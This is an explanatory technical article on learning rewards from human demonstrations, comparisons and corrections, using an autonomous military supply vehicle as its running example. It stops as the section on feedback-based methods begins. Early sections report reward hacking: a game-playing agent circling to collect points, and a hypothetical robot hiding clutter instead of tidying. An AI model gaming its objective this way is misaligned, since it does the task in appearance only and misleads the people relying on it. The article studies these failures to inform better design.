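# Learning human values from behaviour and feedback: the methods, their limits, and their use in autonomous military systems

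## Why values are learned from people, and what people can supply

Value learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which engineers derive a machine's goal from evidence about what people want, instead of specifying it themselves. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers what a person was trying to achieve from what they did. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements of what the machine has done. Both grew out of ordinary reinforcement learning, where a programmer supplies a way to score behaviour and the machine learns by trial and error to earn a high score.

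Reinforcement learning works extremely well when the score it is trained on is right. Chess needs only three numbers (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), and programs trained on them play better than any human. Few jobs outside games come with such a score. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats an older complaint that reinforcement learning gives no help in choosing the score for a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Driving supplies through farming country is harder to score than either task.

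### Goals written by hand

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example of what goes wrong. Researchers trained a program to steer a boat in the racing game Coast Runners. They wanted it to finish the race as fast as possible, but it also earned points for hitting green blocks along the track. DeepMind (2020) later explained that these extra points changed which behaviour scored best. The program worked correctly and maximised the score its designers gave it by steering the boat in circles and hitting the same blocks over and over.

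Designers often make this mistake by rewarding something that usually accompanies success, often to speed up learning. Under hard optimisation, the system then learns to earn the reward without succeeding. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and found such rewards in 13 of them. Some designers rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane or for passing other vehicles. Another penalised lane changes, even though moving over is the safe thing to do when a pedestrian starts behaving unpredictably.

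The size of the job explains the faults in these papers better than carelessness does, since most of them had appeared at leading conferences and journals. Knox and colleagues list what a driving reward would have to cover: progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and the effects on everybody outside the car. The designer then has to combine all of these into a single number. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) note in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that a user understands the task only implicitly, and can often recognise a bad result without being able to write the rule that would have prevented it.

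The problem persists in more capable systems. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of machines that found unexpected solutions, 16 of them newly reported by the researchers involved. Some concern the large pretrained models behind current AI products. The paper's simplest illustration is a hypothetical household robot. Its designer wants a tidy house but rewards it for reducing visible clutter, so it learns to push things under the tables. Anecdotes can't establish how often such failures happen, but these make it hard to dismiss the boat as a quirk of early software.

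Learning the goal from people avoids the need to write everything down, but some of the difficulties listed above remain. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward conforms to the interests of the people it affects, and a reward learned from data needs that measurement as much as one written by hand.

### States, actions, rewards and features

Suppose an army wants a driverless vehicle to carry supplies from a depot to an outpost. Route A takes 2 hours and crosses no farmland. Route B takes 1 hour and crosses 3 km of farmland, where the wheels will damage crops.

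In reinforcement learning, a state is what the system records about the situation at one moment, such as position, fuel, load and time of day. An action is something the vehicle can do next, such as turn, brake or carry straight on. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each state. A reward function gives each state or action a number, and training adjusts the policy to make the total of those numbers as large as possible.

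Researchers usually count later rewards for less than earlier ones. If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the discounted return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. This looks like a technicality, but it carries a value judgement of its own. With γ at 0.99 per minute, a delivery worth 100 points on arrival counts for about 55 at the start of a one-hour trip and about 30 at the start of a two-hour trip, so the setting favours route B before anyone has expressed a view about speed. On trips this short an engineer can set γ to 1 and simply add the rewards up, which gives each route one total, R(A) or R(B).

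Defining the reward in terms of features, which are measurable properties of a situation or route, keeps the reward function manageable. This example needs only two features, hours of travel and kilometres of farmland. If each hour subtracts w₁ points from the reward and each kilometre of farmland subtracts w₂, then R(A) = −2w₁ and R(B) = −w₁ − 3w₂. The two weights fully describe this vehicle's values. Leaving out a feature, such as the risk of ambush, is equivalent to setting its weight to zero.

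### What people can supply

A demonstration is a recorded example of a person doing the task. It requires more of that person than other kinds of feedback do, because they have to be good at the task. Leike and colleagues add that the demonstrator must work out which early choices lead to a good result later, and that a machine following demonstrated behaviour usually does not perform much better than the demonstrator. Sometimes the recordings already exist because people do the task every day. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published use of IRL, in which researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved overall route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. An army with years of convoy logs also has existing recordings to learn from, though on a smaller scale.

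Comparisons are easier to give than demonstrations. A person can watch two recorded trips and pick the better one without needing to know how to drive. Leike and colleagues base their research programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, people can train a machine to do things they could not do themselves. In theory, comparisons also provide more information, because they can set any trip against any other, whereas a demonstration shows only that one route is better than the alternatives from the same starting point. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons therefore rule out more candidate rewards than demonstrations or corrections do.

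The proof concerns what all possible comparisons could reveal together. Each comparison gives only a little evidence, and a budget can pay for only so many. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) tested the kinds of evidence separately and together in small simulated worlds. They used a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly the score of a system trained on the true reward. In a lunar-landing task, 32 demonstrations gave a score of 115.7 and 256 comparisons gave 47.5. The order reversed in a small grid world with traps, where one demonstration gave 46.5 and 64 comparisons gave 78.3. A program generated all the feedback, so the tests don't reflect the fatigue or inconsistency of real judges. Still, the results are enough to rule out a general ranking of the methods.

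When to ask for each kind of feedback matters more than which kind is best overall. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) reports experiments in which demonstrations were most informative early on, when the machine had almost no information about the reward, and comparisons were more useful later, for fine adjustment. That order suits the supply vehicle. A few dozen recorded trips would establish that it should get to the outpost and stay out of ditches, and officers could then compare close cases.

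An officer can rate a single trip in a few seconds, giving it, say, 4 out of 5. Ratings put trips in order but give little information about how far apart they are, since the step from 2 to 3 may be far larger than the step from 4 to 5. In simulations by Baur and colleagues, ratings reliably identified the goal but revealed little about the ground around it. Ratings also depend on expectations. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to what they had expected. Ratings make most sense for sorting many recorded trips into good and bad. A compromise between rating and comparing is to ask how much better one trip is than another, and *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites findings that such graded comparisons work better than either-or answers.

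A person makes a correction while the machine is running. For example, a passenger nudges a vehicle's steering away from a field, and the software treats the nudge both as an instruction for that moment and as a sign of what the person wants in general. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) traces this idea through research on robot arms and adds a variant in which the person moves objects in the scene instead of pushing the robot. Corrections require someone to be present and alert, and they give only local information. In a worked example by Jeon and colleagues, a robot crossing a room learned from a correction to avoid the rug, but learned nothing about where to go, because every possible correction ended at the same destination. Corrections suit a system that already gets most things right.

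When someone presses a button to stop the system, the engineer learns that its behaviour had become unacceptable, but not what it should have done instead. Baur and colleagues found that stops identified the bad regions of their simulated worlds well but gave little guidance about the good ones, so they are useful alongside demonstrations. In one grid world, a demonstration alone scored 95 and a demonstration combined with stops scored 100. A trip that nobody interrupts is also weak evidence that the behaviour was acceptable, provided somebody was watching. The main drawback of stops is that they come after the vehicle has started to do something wrong, so engineers should not plan to collect many of them outside a simulator or a test range.

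People also leave evidence of what they value without meaning to. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot can infer from a clean carpet beside a worn path that the residents avoid walking on the carpet. Similarly, a field without tyre tracks next to a busy military road suggests that drivers avoid the field. On this view, even a hand-written reward is useful as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind.

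### Copying the driver, or inferring the reward

An engineer who has demonstrations of driving can use them without inferring a reward. The simplest method is direct imitation, or behavioural cloning, which trains a network to output whatever the driver did in each recorded state. Its advantages are that it needs no theory of why the driver acted, does not assume that the driver acted well, and has no second round of training in which the network could learn to exploit flaws in a score.

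Learning by copying recorded behaviour is weak in situations the recordings don't cover. Dean Pomerleau encountered this problem in 1988 with ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van from human driving. Competent drivers stay on the road, so the recordings contained almost no examples of how to get back onto it. A small steering error could put the van in a position where the network had no example to copy, and errors there led to further errors.

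Inferring the reward assumes that the driver's reasons will still apply in situations where the driver's movements do not. Economists have long made the same assumption. Rawat and Rust compare imitation to statistical models that summarise behaviour, and IRL to "structural" models that recover preferences. They give the example of the Danish tax on new cars, which has been very high for a long time with little variation, so past behaviour alone cannot show what a cut would do. Economists therefore estimated what car buyers want and calculated how they would behave under other tax rates. Similarly, if shelling closes route A and engineers open a route C, which takes half an hour to drive and crosses 5 km of crops, a model that copies the driver has no past choice of route C to imitate. The weights w₁ and w₂ can be used to evaluate the new route immediately, but any errors in them will affect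 the result.

Leike and colleagues see a further advantage in separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. If people can understand the reward function, they can check what the system is aiming for before it drives. This is easy when the reward function has two weights, but it is still an aspiration when it has 360 million parameters.

Baur and colleagues tested whether learned rewards cope better than imitation when conditions change. They learned rewards in one version of each simulated world, altered the physics, and retrained the policy on the unchanged reward. When they increased gravity and wind in the landing task, the imitating system got much worse, while policies trained on a reward from demonstrations, or from all the kinds of evidence together, declined far less. In the grid worlds, however, policies trained on several of the rewards learned from a single kind of evidence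 deteriorated about as fast as imitation did. Engineers also have to be able to retrain the policy in the new conditions, which is simple in a simulator but may be impossible during an operation. Imitation therefore remains a sensible choice for a vehicle that repeats the same few roads with plenty of recorded traffic, but the case for inferring a reward gets stronger the more the roads change.

### Noisily rational choice

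To infer a reward from behaviour, an engineer has to assume how the two are linked. Perfect rationality is too strict an assumption, because a single odd choice would contradict any sensible reward. Engineers usually assume noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often and the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its reward.

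P(option) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The probability that a person chooses an option is exp(β × reward) for that option, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the options. Economists have used this formula, called the logit model, for decades. The number β measures how closely the person's choices follow the reward. The person picks at random when β is 0, and the probability of picking the best option approaches 1 as β grows.

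Suppose that, over many supply runs, an experienced driver takes route A 80% of the time and route B the rest. The formula gives the ratio of the two probabilities as exp(β × [R(A) − R(B)]), and the observed ratio is 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. Hence β × [R(A) − R(B)] = ln 4, and with β = 1 the reward gap between A and B is about 1.39. If the record covers only ten trips, this estimate is imprecise. Nine trips on A instead of eight would have raised it to 2.20, and seven would have lowered it to 0.85.

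The formula applies beyond driving. Jeon and colleagues showed that an engineer can interpret many kinds of evidence the same way, by asking what the person chose and what they could have chosen instead.

| What the person does | What the person chose | What the person passed over |
|---|---|---|
| Drives the trip | The route driven | Every other route open to the driver |
| Compares two trips | The preferred trip | The other trip |
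| Approves or disapproves of a trip | On approval, the trip as it was | The trip the person had expected |
| Nudges the steering | The trip with that nudge worked in | The trip with any other nudge |
| Stops the vehicle | The trip so far, then standing still | The trip the vehicle was about to make |

Errors arise in the right-hand column. A comparison is the only case in which the engineer knows for certain which options the person considered. If the driver had never heard of route B, the engineer could learn nothing about crops from eight trips on route A.

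The other weakness is that the trips determine only the product of β and the gap, not β itself. A driver with β = 2 and a gap of 0.69 would produce the same record. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the common form of the model sets β to 1, and that estimating β requires a calibration task in which the true reward is already known. *RLHF-Blender* (2023) describes such a calibration phase, with a separate β for each kind of feedback, and reports that researchers usually assume a value.

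Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, because the learner then treats mistakes as deliberate choices. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) supports this with theory and experiments, and simulations by Baur and colleagues are consistent with it. When they made demonstrations noisier than the model assumed, a system that learned from demonstrations alone fell to between 10 and 19 per cent of its normal performance in two grid worlds. Adding the other kinds of evidence raised this only to between 38 and 50 per cent. When comparisons were noisier than assumed, the combined system's performance fell by a tenth or less.

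The noise in a person's choices has at least two possible explanations. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for a person who settles for a nearly best option. In the economic tradition that Rawat and Rust describe, the person may be choosing well, using information that the observer lacks. On the two days in ten when the driver took route B, the driver may have been carrying blood for the field hospital, which made the faster route the right choice. An engineer who treats those choices as errors will build a vehicle that takes the slower route even when it is carrying blood.

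### Three meanings of "human values"

The gap of 1.39 describes what one driver tends to do, and it is a stretch to call that a human value. Researchers also define value alignment loosely. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that some researchers use the term to mean matching objective functions, others use it to mean agreeing on norms, and many give a broad aim or no definition. For the supply vehicle, it helps to distinguish three things.

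Choices and ratings most directly measure an operator's preferences. This driver may avoid route B out of concern for the farmers, or because the track is rough and the seat is bad, and the record of trips would look the same either way. An organisation's rules are different from its operators' preferences. A transport unit may forbid its vehicles to cross farmland without permission, and it will have written that rule down, so there is little reason to infer it from anyone's habits. Moral and legal norms bind both the driver and the unit. The farmer has a claim not to lose the crop needlessly, even if everyone at the depot is indifferent to it.

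Problems arise when an engineer gives a method evidence about one of these and treats the output as another. Suppose a rule forbids crossing the fields and the driver breaks it on two days in ten. A model of noisily rational choice converts the rule into a modest penalty, which a sufficiently urgent delivery will outweigh. If the driver broke the rule less often, the penalty would be larger, but a more urgent delivery could still outweigh it. Jeon and colleagues accept that designers of safety-critical systems may have to impose some constraints in advance, whatever the users' behaviour suggests. Leike and colleagues leave outside their scope the questions of whose preferences should count and what to do when people disagree. An army has to answer these questions, because the driver, the unit and the farmer may each want the vehicle to take a different road.

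## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

An engineer with recordings of supply trips could look for the weights by trial and error. They would pick values for w₁ and w₂, let a planner find the best route under them, and check whether the vehicle then drives as the driver did. IRL algorithms automate this search. They differ in how they define a match with the driver's behaviour, and in which reward they choose when several produce a match.

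### Rewards that make the driver optimal

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), began with the easiest case, in which the engineer knows the driver's whole policy and assumes that no other policy would do better. They worked out which rewards fit that assumption. The Bellman equation splits the value of a state into the reward there and the discounted value of what follows:

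V(s) = R(s) + γ × (average V of the next state)

If the reward depends only on the current state, R(s) is the same whatever the driver does next, so it cancels when the engineer compares two actions. Songhwai Oh shows in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in every state, the driver's action must then lead to a next state worth at least as much, on average, as the next state after any other action. Since V adds up rewards along the driver's own policy, each condition is a linear inequality in the rewards, which standard software can handle.

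For a driver who always takes route A, the conditions reduce to −2w₁ ≥ −w₁ − 3w₂, or w₁ ≤ 3w₂. The penalty for an hour can be at most three times the penalty for a kilometre of crops. Many pairs of weights satisfy this condition, including w₁ = w₂ = 0, under which every route ties for best. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) credits Ng and Russell with first noticing this ambiguity. Later algorithms manage it in different ways but do not remove it.

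Ng and Russell picked one reward by looking for the widest margin between the driver's action and the second-best action. Larger rewards produce larger margins, so the search needs a cap. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list the cap along with a penalty that pushes most rewards towards zero. For the supply vehicle, the margin is 3w₂ − w₁. If both weights must lie between −1 and 1, the margin is widest at w₂ = 1 and w₁ = −1, which rewards the vehicle for every hour on the road. Subtracting 2 points for each unit of weight changes the answer to w₂ = 1 and w₁ = 0, so time no longer affects the reward. Neither reward is a believable account of a supply driver. The margin breaks ties, but it contains no information about how people trade time against crops.

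The assumption of a perfect driver causes more trouble. The driver in the earlier example takes route A on 80% of trips and route B on the rest. A perfect driver would take both routes only if they tied exactly, at w₁ = 3w₂, even if the driver took route B just once in a thousand trips. The Brown slides describe the original proposal as an important first step but not very practical.

### Matching the driver's averages

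In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) found a way to get good driving without identifying the true reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected total reward depends only on the weights and the average amount of each feature it accumulates. The driver averages 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 hours and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 km of farmland per trip, for an expected total of −1.8w₁ − 0.6w₂. A vehicle with the same averages has the same expected total, whatever w₁ and w₂ are.

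A near match is almost as good. Writing μ for a policy's list of feature averages,

|w·μ(vehicle) − w·μ(driver)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(vehicle) − μ(driver)‖

where ‖ ‖ is ordinary geometric length. If the vehicle takes route A on 85% of trips, it averages 1.85 hours and 0.45 km, a distance of 0.16 from the driver's averages. When the true weights have a length of at most 1, the vehicle's expected total is within 0.16 points of the driver's.

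The algorithm matches the driver in rounds. It keeps a collection of policies, starting with an arbitrary one, and looks for the weights under which the driver outscores all of them by the widest margin. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for those weights, which joins the collection. The rounds stop when no weights give the driver more than a negligible lead. Suppose the first policy is always to take route B. The driver spends 0.8 hours more and crosses 2.4 km less than this policy on average, so the first weights reward hours and penalise kilometres in the ratio 1 to 3. The best policy under those weights is always to take route A. The driver's averages lie on the straight line between the averages of these two policies, so the search ends. A vehicle that picks A with probability 0.8 before each trip matches the driver's averages exactly, even though the weights that led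 to this mix reward longer journeys.

Abbeel and Ng also proved how many demonstrations are enough in the worst case. With two features, about 1,750 demonstrations give a 95% probability that the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by no more than a tenth of the largest possible total. In their experiments on a simulated 128-by-128 grid, the learner came close to the expert after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than methods that copied the expert's actions needed.

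They also built a simulated highway on which one of them demonstrated five styles of driving for two minutes each. Matching the demonstrator's performance is useful only if the demonstrator is good, and one of the styles was to hit as many other cars as possible. The policy learned from that demonstration spent about 13% of its time in collisions, against 12% in the demonstration itself, and the inferred reward gave collisions a positive weight.

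Abbeel's later work on helicopters brought IRL wide attention. As Arora and Doshi recount, researchers recorded an expert flying a remote-controlled helicopter and used IRL to learn the operator's trade-offs among 24 features. They then used the learned reward to train a controller, which flew the real helicopter through advanced manoeuvres. People still had to choose the features. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee weakens if the true reward depends on anything the engineer left out, and the possible loss grows with the size of the omitted part. For a supply vehicle with no feature for the risk of ambush, the omitted part could be most of the true reward.

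### Learning costs that carry over to new maps

The averages also apply only to particular roads, so if the unit moves to another valley, the engineer has no driver's averages to match. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, learned from example paths on several maps, each with its own start and destination, and looked for a single set of weights that would work on all of them. Mobile robots of the time commonly assigned a cost to each patch of ground and took the path with the lowest total cost. Engineers set those costs by hand and adjusted them until the robot drove as they wanted.

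Maximum margin planning requires the demonstrated path to score higher than every other path, by a margin that grows with the difference between them. A path that strays from the demonstration for a few metres may score only slightly lower, while one that takes a completely different route must score much lower. To enforce this, the algorithm temporarily adds a bonus to ground that the demonstrator avoided, runs the planner, and compares the ground on the planned path with the ground on the demonstrated one. It then shifts the weights towards the features of the demonstration. If the demonstrated path scores highest despite the bonus, its lead will be larger once the bonus is removed.

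Ratliff and colleagues gave the algorithm a satellite image and a single example path that followed a road. On a different part of the map, the planner kept to the roads. When the example was instead a single path hidden among trees, it kept to the trees. They show these results as pictures, so the evidence is suggestive rather than statistical. On a second map, they measured how the algorithm compared with a classifier trained to predict the demonstrator's next step. The classifier was right 70 to 85% of the time, but its complete paths matched the demonstrations poorly.

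The method also lets engineers add what they already know, for example that one kind of ground must cost at least twice as much as another. An army could use such a rule to keep the cost assigned to an hour above zero. Researchers later tested this approach on Crusher, an unmanned military vehicle.

Inconsistent drivers remain a problem. Eight trips in ten require route A to score higher than route B, and the other two require the reverse. Maximum margin planning penalises violations of these requirements but still allows them, so it learns a reward that favours route A and sends the vehicle that way every time. That is acceptable if the army wants only one good route, but the method can't estimate how likely a driver is to take route B, and it discards whatever reasons the driver had for taking it on those two trips.

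### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to matching averages and dealt with a gap in the earlier method. With only two routes, 80:20 is the only mixture that gives the driver's averages, but with twenty routes a great many mixtures would. Ziebart and colleagues chose the most evenly spread one, which has the highest entropy, so that the model expresses no preference beyond what the averages require. That mixture has the form

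P(route) = exp(θ·f(route)) / Z(θ)

where f(route) lists the route's feature totals, θ lists the weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all routes. This is the formula for noisily rational choice, applied to whole routes, with β folded into the weights. The weights in θ are points added per hour and per kilometre, so the first is −w₁ and the second is −w₂.

Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded trips as probable as possible. If f̃ is the average of the features over the recorded trips, the average log-probability of a trip is

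L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ)

The slope of the first term with respect to θ is f̃. The slope of log Z(θ) is the sum of f(route) × exp(θ·f(route)) over all routes, divided by Z(θ). Since exp(θ·f(route)) / Z(θ) is P(route), that sum is the average of the features that the model expects. Hence

gradient = observed feature counts − expected feature counts

If the recorded driver covers less farmland than the model predicts, the weight on farmland goes down. The fit is complete when the model's averages match the driver's.

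For the supply vehicle, the observed averages are 1.8 hours and 0.6 km. At zero weights the model gives each route a probability of one half, so the expected averages are 1.5 hours and 1.5 km. The first step is therefore (+0.3, −0.9). Adding the full gradient at each step gives the following sequence.

| Steps taken | Points per hour | Points per km | Probability of route A | Observed minus expected |
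|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | +0.30 hours, −0.90 km |
| 1 | +0.30 | −0.90 | 95% | −0.15 hours, +0.46 km |
| 2 | +0.15 | −0.44 | 81% | −0.01 hours, +0.04 km |
| At convergence | +0.14 | −0.42 | 80% | 0 hours, 0 km |

The first step overshoots, and later steps correct it. The final weights reproduce the driver's choices perfectly and score route A 1.39 points above route B, the gap calculated earlier from those choices. Taken literally, the weights also imply that the driver enjoys long journeys.

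The record contains only two routes, and the slower one always avoids the crops. It therefore cannot show whether the driver prefers longer trips or wants to avoid crop damage, and the fit attributes the driver's choice to both. A driver who loses 1 point per hour and 0.80 points per kilometre would choose the same route. The two sets of weights would lead to different choices if the vehicle had a third option, such as a three-hour detour that also avoids the farmland. Under the fitted weights the detour earns 0.42 points and route A earns 0.28, so a vehicle trained on them would take an extra hour to deliver its supplies. Forbidding a positive weight on hours would prevent this, but the fit would then set that weight to zero, and the detour and route A would score the same. The engineer could learn more about the trade-off from trips on other roads, where time and crop damage vary separately.

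Ziebart and colleagues had much richer data. They collected GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, on a network of over 300,000 road segments, and described each route by 22 feature counts. On 7,403 trips held back from training, they compared each model's most likely route with the one the driver took. Maximum entropy IRL got at least nine tenths of the route right on 53% of trips, compared with 47% for maximum margin planning and 43% for choosing the fastest route. The gain was modest, and on nearly half of the trips the prediction still missed more than a tenth of the route, even though the drivers knew the city and the model was given the destination.

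The derivation also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. When the outcome is uncertain, as with a vehicle that might bog down in mud, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that works if chance has little effect on the driver's behaviour. Later researchers reworked the model for cases where chance matters more.

### Keeping a distribution over rewards

Maximum entropy IRL gives probabilities for routes, but it still returns one set of weights. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), kept a probability for every candidate reward. The engineer starts with a prior, which states how plausible each reward is before seeing any trips, and multiplies it by the probability of the recorded trips under that reward:

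P(reward | trips) ∝ P(trips | reward) × P(reward)

The result, the posterior, shows how much the ten trips establish. Eight trips on A and two on B are about seven times as probable if the gap is 1.39 points as they are if the driver has no preference. That favours the 1.39-point gap but doesn't rule out a driver with no preference.

The prior can also decide between rewards that the trips cannot distinguish. For example, the fitted reward that adds points for hours and the alternative that subtracts 1 point per hour assign exactly the same probability to the recorded trips. An engineer who thought the second was 19 times as plausible beforehand will still think so afterwards, however many trips are recorded. Most people would share that prior about hours, but they may not agree on how much a farmer's crop is worth, and there the engineer's opinion would become part of the vehicle's reward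 without any evidence to support it.

Bayesian IRL usually applies the noisily rational formula to each action, using its Q-value, which is the total reward expected from taking that action and then the best available actions. Ziebart and colleagues object that this makes predictions depend on the layout of the roads. In their example, three equally good routes lead to a destination, but two of them share a first stretch. The action-by-action model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, because the driver has two options at the start. The prediction changes for the journey back. Applying the formula to whole routes gives each route a probability of one third. The difference was small on the taxi data, where the action-by-action model got 50% of trips nearly right and the whole-route model got 53%.

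### The planning problem inside the loop

When the engineer knows the driver's whole policy, they can solve Ng and Russell's inequalities without running a planner. The later algorithms, in their original forms, have to work out the best or most likely behaviour under a candidate reward before they can improve that reward, which means solving a planning problem inside the learning loop, often many times. This is easy with two routes, but a driver who can turn left or right at each of 30 junctions has about a billion possible routes, too many to list.

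Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing every possible route by calculating in two passes. The first works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, and the second works forwards from the start to add up how often the driver would use each road. This works for a city if the map is known and each road is one state. But a robot whose state includes its speed, its slope and the positions of other vehicles has far more states than a map has roads.

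Sampling requires even more computation. Ramachandran and Amir's method samples from the posterior by repeatedly proposing a small change to the reward and accepting or rejecting it. If each proposal requires a one-minute planning run, 5,000 proposals take about three and a half days.

Deep IRL replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, so the engineer no longer has to assume that each kilometre of crops lowers the reward by the same amount or that time and terrain contribute separately. Training can still use the maximum entropy gradient. The difference between observed and expected visits to each state determines whether the reward there should rise or fall, and backpropagation carries that adjustment to the network's parameters. The network makes it easier to specify features, but a planner still has to compute the expected visits. The approach can scale when the roads are known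 and the recordings are plentiful, as in the Google Maps model with 360 million parameters.

Adversarial IRL shortens the planning step. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as a contest in which one part learns to tell the expert from the learner and the other looks for a policy that can pass as the expert. Adversarial methods make both parts neural networks and update them in turn. They improve the policy slightly after each change to the reward instead of solving for it completely, and the policy needs only a simulator to practise in. However, once the policy matches the expert perfectly, the network that judges it can no longer tell the two apart and may give every action the same score. This leaves no reward to use in new environments, unless the designers built the network to keep one.

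In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) argue that this coupling is a flaw in IRL generally. If the policy never explores some part of the world during training, the reward function is never trained to assign value to it. They propose learning a score directly from expert data, without involving a policy, so that people can inspect and correct the score separately. They support the proposal with only a small illustration, in which the learned reward is wrongly high in one area until an audit finds and repairs the error. The method also gives up some of IRL's appeal, because the score measures resemblance to the expert's data, whereas IRL aimed to learn why the driver chose a road.

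### Approximating the posterior

More recent Bayesian methods get rid of most of the planning by working backwards. Finding Q-values from a reward is hard, but finding the reward from Q-values takes one subtraction:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average, over next states, of the best Q-value there)

If the best total from a junction onwards is 60 points, and the total from the depot when the driver takes the road to that junction is 57, then with γ = 1 the reward for the road must be −3. An algorithm can therefore propose Q-values, check them against the driver's choices, and calculate the reward from them without running a planner. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used this approach in ValueWalk, the first sampling method for Bayesian IRL in continuous spaces. ValueWalk scaled better than the earlier sampler on worlds with a finite number of states, but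 sampling remained slow when the reward had many dimensions.

Instead of sampling from the posterior, variational methods approximate it with a simpler distribution, usually a bell curve, adjusting its centre and width until it comes close to the true posterior. AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) did this for rewards but kept only one best guess of the Q-values. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) introduced QVIRL, which also keeps a distribution over the Q-values. A neural network gives each Q-value a mean and a spread, and estimates how errors in different Q-values are correlated.

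Bajgar and colleagues first tested whether the uncertainty estimates were calibrated, meaning that a 90% interval contains the true reward 90% of the time. They created 100 random grid worlds of 64 squares and supplied five demonstrations of five steps in each, so the demonstrations left out most of every world. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward for 90% of squares, compared with 89% for ValueWalk, the reference method, and only 52% for AVRIL.

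Policies trained on the average reward under each posterior scored 75 for ValueWalk, 71 for QVIRL and −22 for AVRIL, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best possible. The researchers also trained cautious policies, which aim to do well in the worst tenth of the cases that the posterior allows. For QVIRL, this lowered the ordinary score from 71 to 67 and raised the worst-tenth score only from 49.0 to 49.7, which is well within the margin of error. QVIRL appears to describe the middle of the posterior better than the extremes, which an army would care about most.

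In a lunar-landing task and a simulated highway, QVIRL reached expert-level performance with fewer demonstrations than the other methods and varied less from run to run. All the methods reached that level with 15 demonstrations for landing and three for the highway. QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw screen images, which no earlier Bayesian IRL method had done. From 20 demonstrations, it scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that, unlike QVIRL, does not estimate uncertainty, scored only slightly higher, with 20.0 and 740.

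They are more clearly useful for deciding which demonstration to ask for next. When QVIRL chose the starting points, it learned nearly as well as ValueWalk in grid worlds, and it did much better in the landing task than with random starting points. An army could use this to send a driver down the road that would reduce uncertainty the most, instead of recording another fifty trips on route A.

The tests favoured the method because the demonstrators in the grid worlds and Atari games were programs that chose by the noisily rational formula QVIRL assumes. A 90% interval isn't guaranteed to be right 90% of the time for a human driver who sometimes carries blood and whose record doesn't mention it. Bajgar and colleagues also note that the posterior is trained only where there are data. They recommend adding recordings from other policies so that the estimates cover states the expert never visited.

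### Choosing a method

An engineer should consider the data before the algorithm. With only two routes to learn from, every method above would struggle to separate the supply vehicle drivers' concern for time from their concern for crop damage. A week of trips on different roads would help more than a better optimiser. If the roads will stay the same and the drivers are good, the engineer can simply match their average travel time and crop damage, without claiming to know what they value.

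Maximum margin planning is a reasonable choice when the vehicle has to plan on new maps, the engineer can name the relevant features, and the drivers mostly agree. It works with fast existing planners and accepts rules about relative costs. Maximum entropy IRL suits cases where the drivers' choices vary, or where an army also wants to predict where a human convoy will go. With either method, someone should check whether the fitted weights make sense. That check would have immediately shown that the vehicle's weights rewarded long journeys.

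Deep IRL is worth using when nobody can list the features and there are enough recordings to learn them, though the engineer can then no longer interpret the weights. Adversarial IRL suits the same situation if planning takes too much computation and a good simulator is available. When demonstrations are few and mistakes would be serious, a Bayesian method is the better starting point, with sampling for small problems and QVIRL for larger ones. Before relying on the method's intervals, the engineer should test it on simulated drivers whose rewards are known and whose choices depart from the noisily rational formula in the ways real drivers' choices do.

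## Inferring a reward from comparisons and ratings

Suppose the army buys a supply vehicle with eight independently steered wheels, which no driver can yet control well. IRL would have no good demonstrations to learn from, but officers could still compare the vehicle's trips. RLHF turns these comparisons into a reward function.

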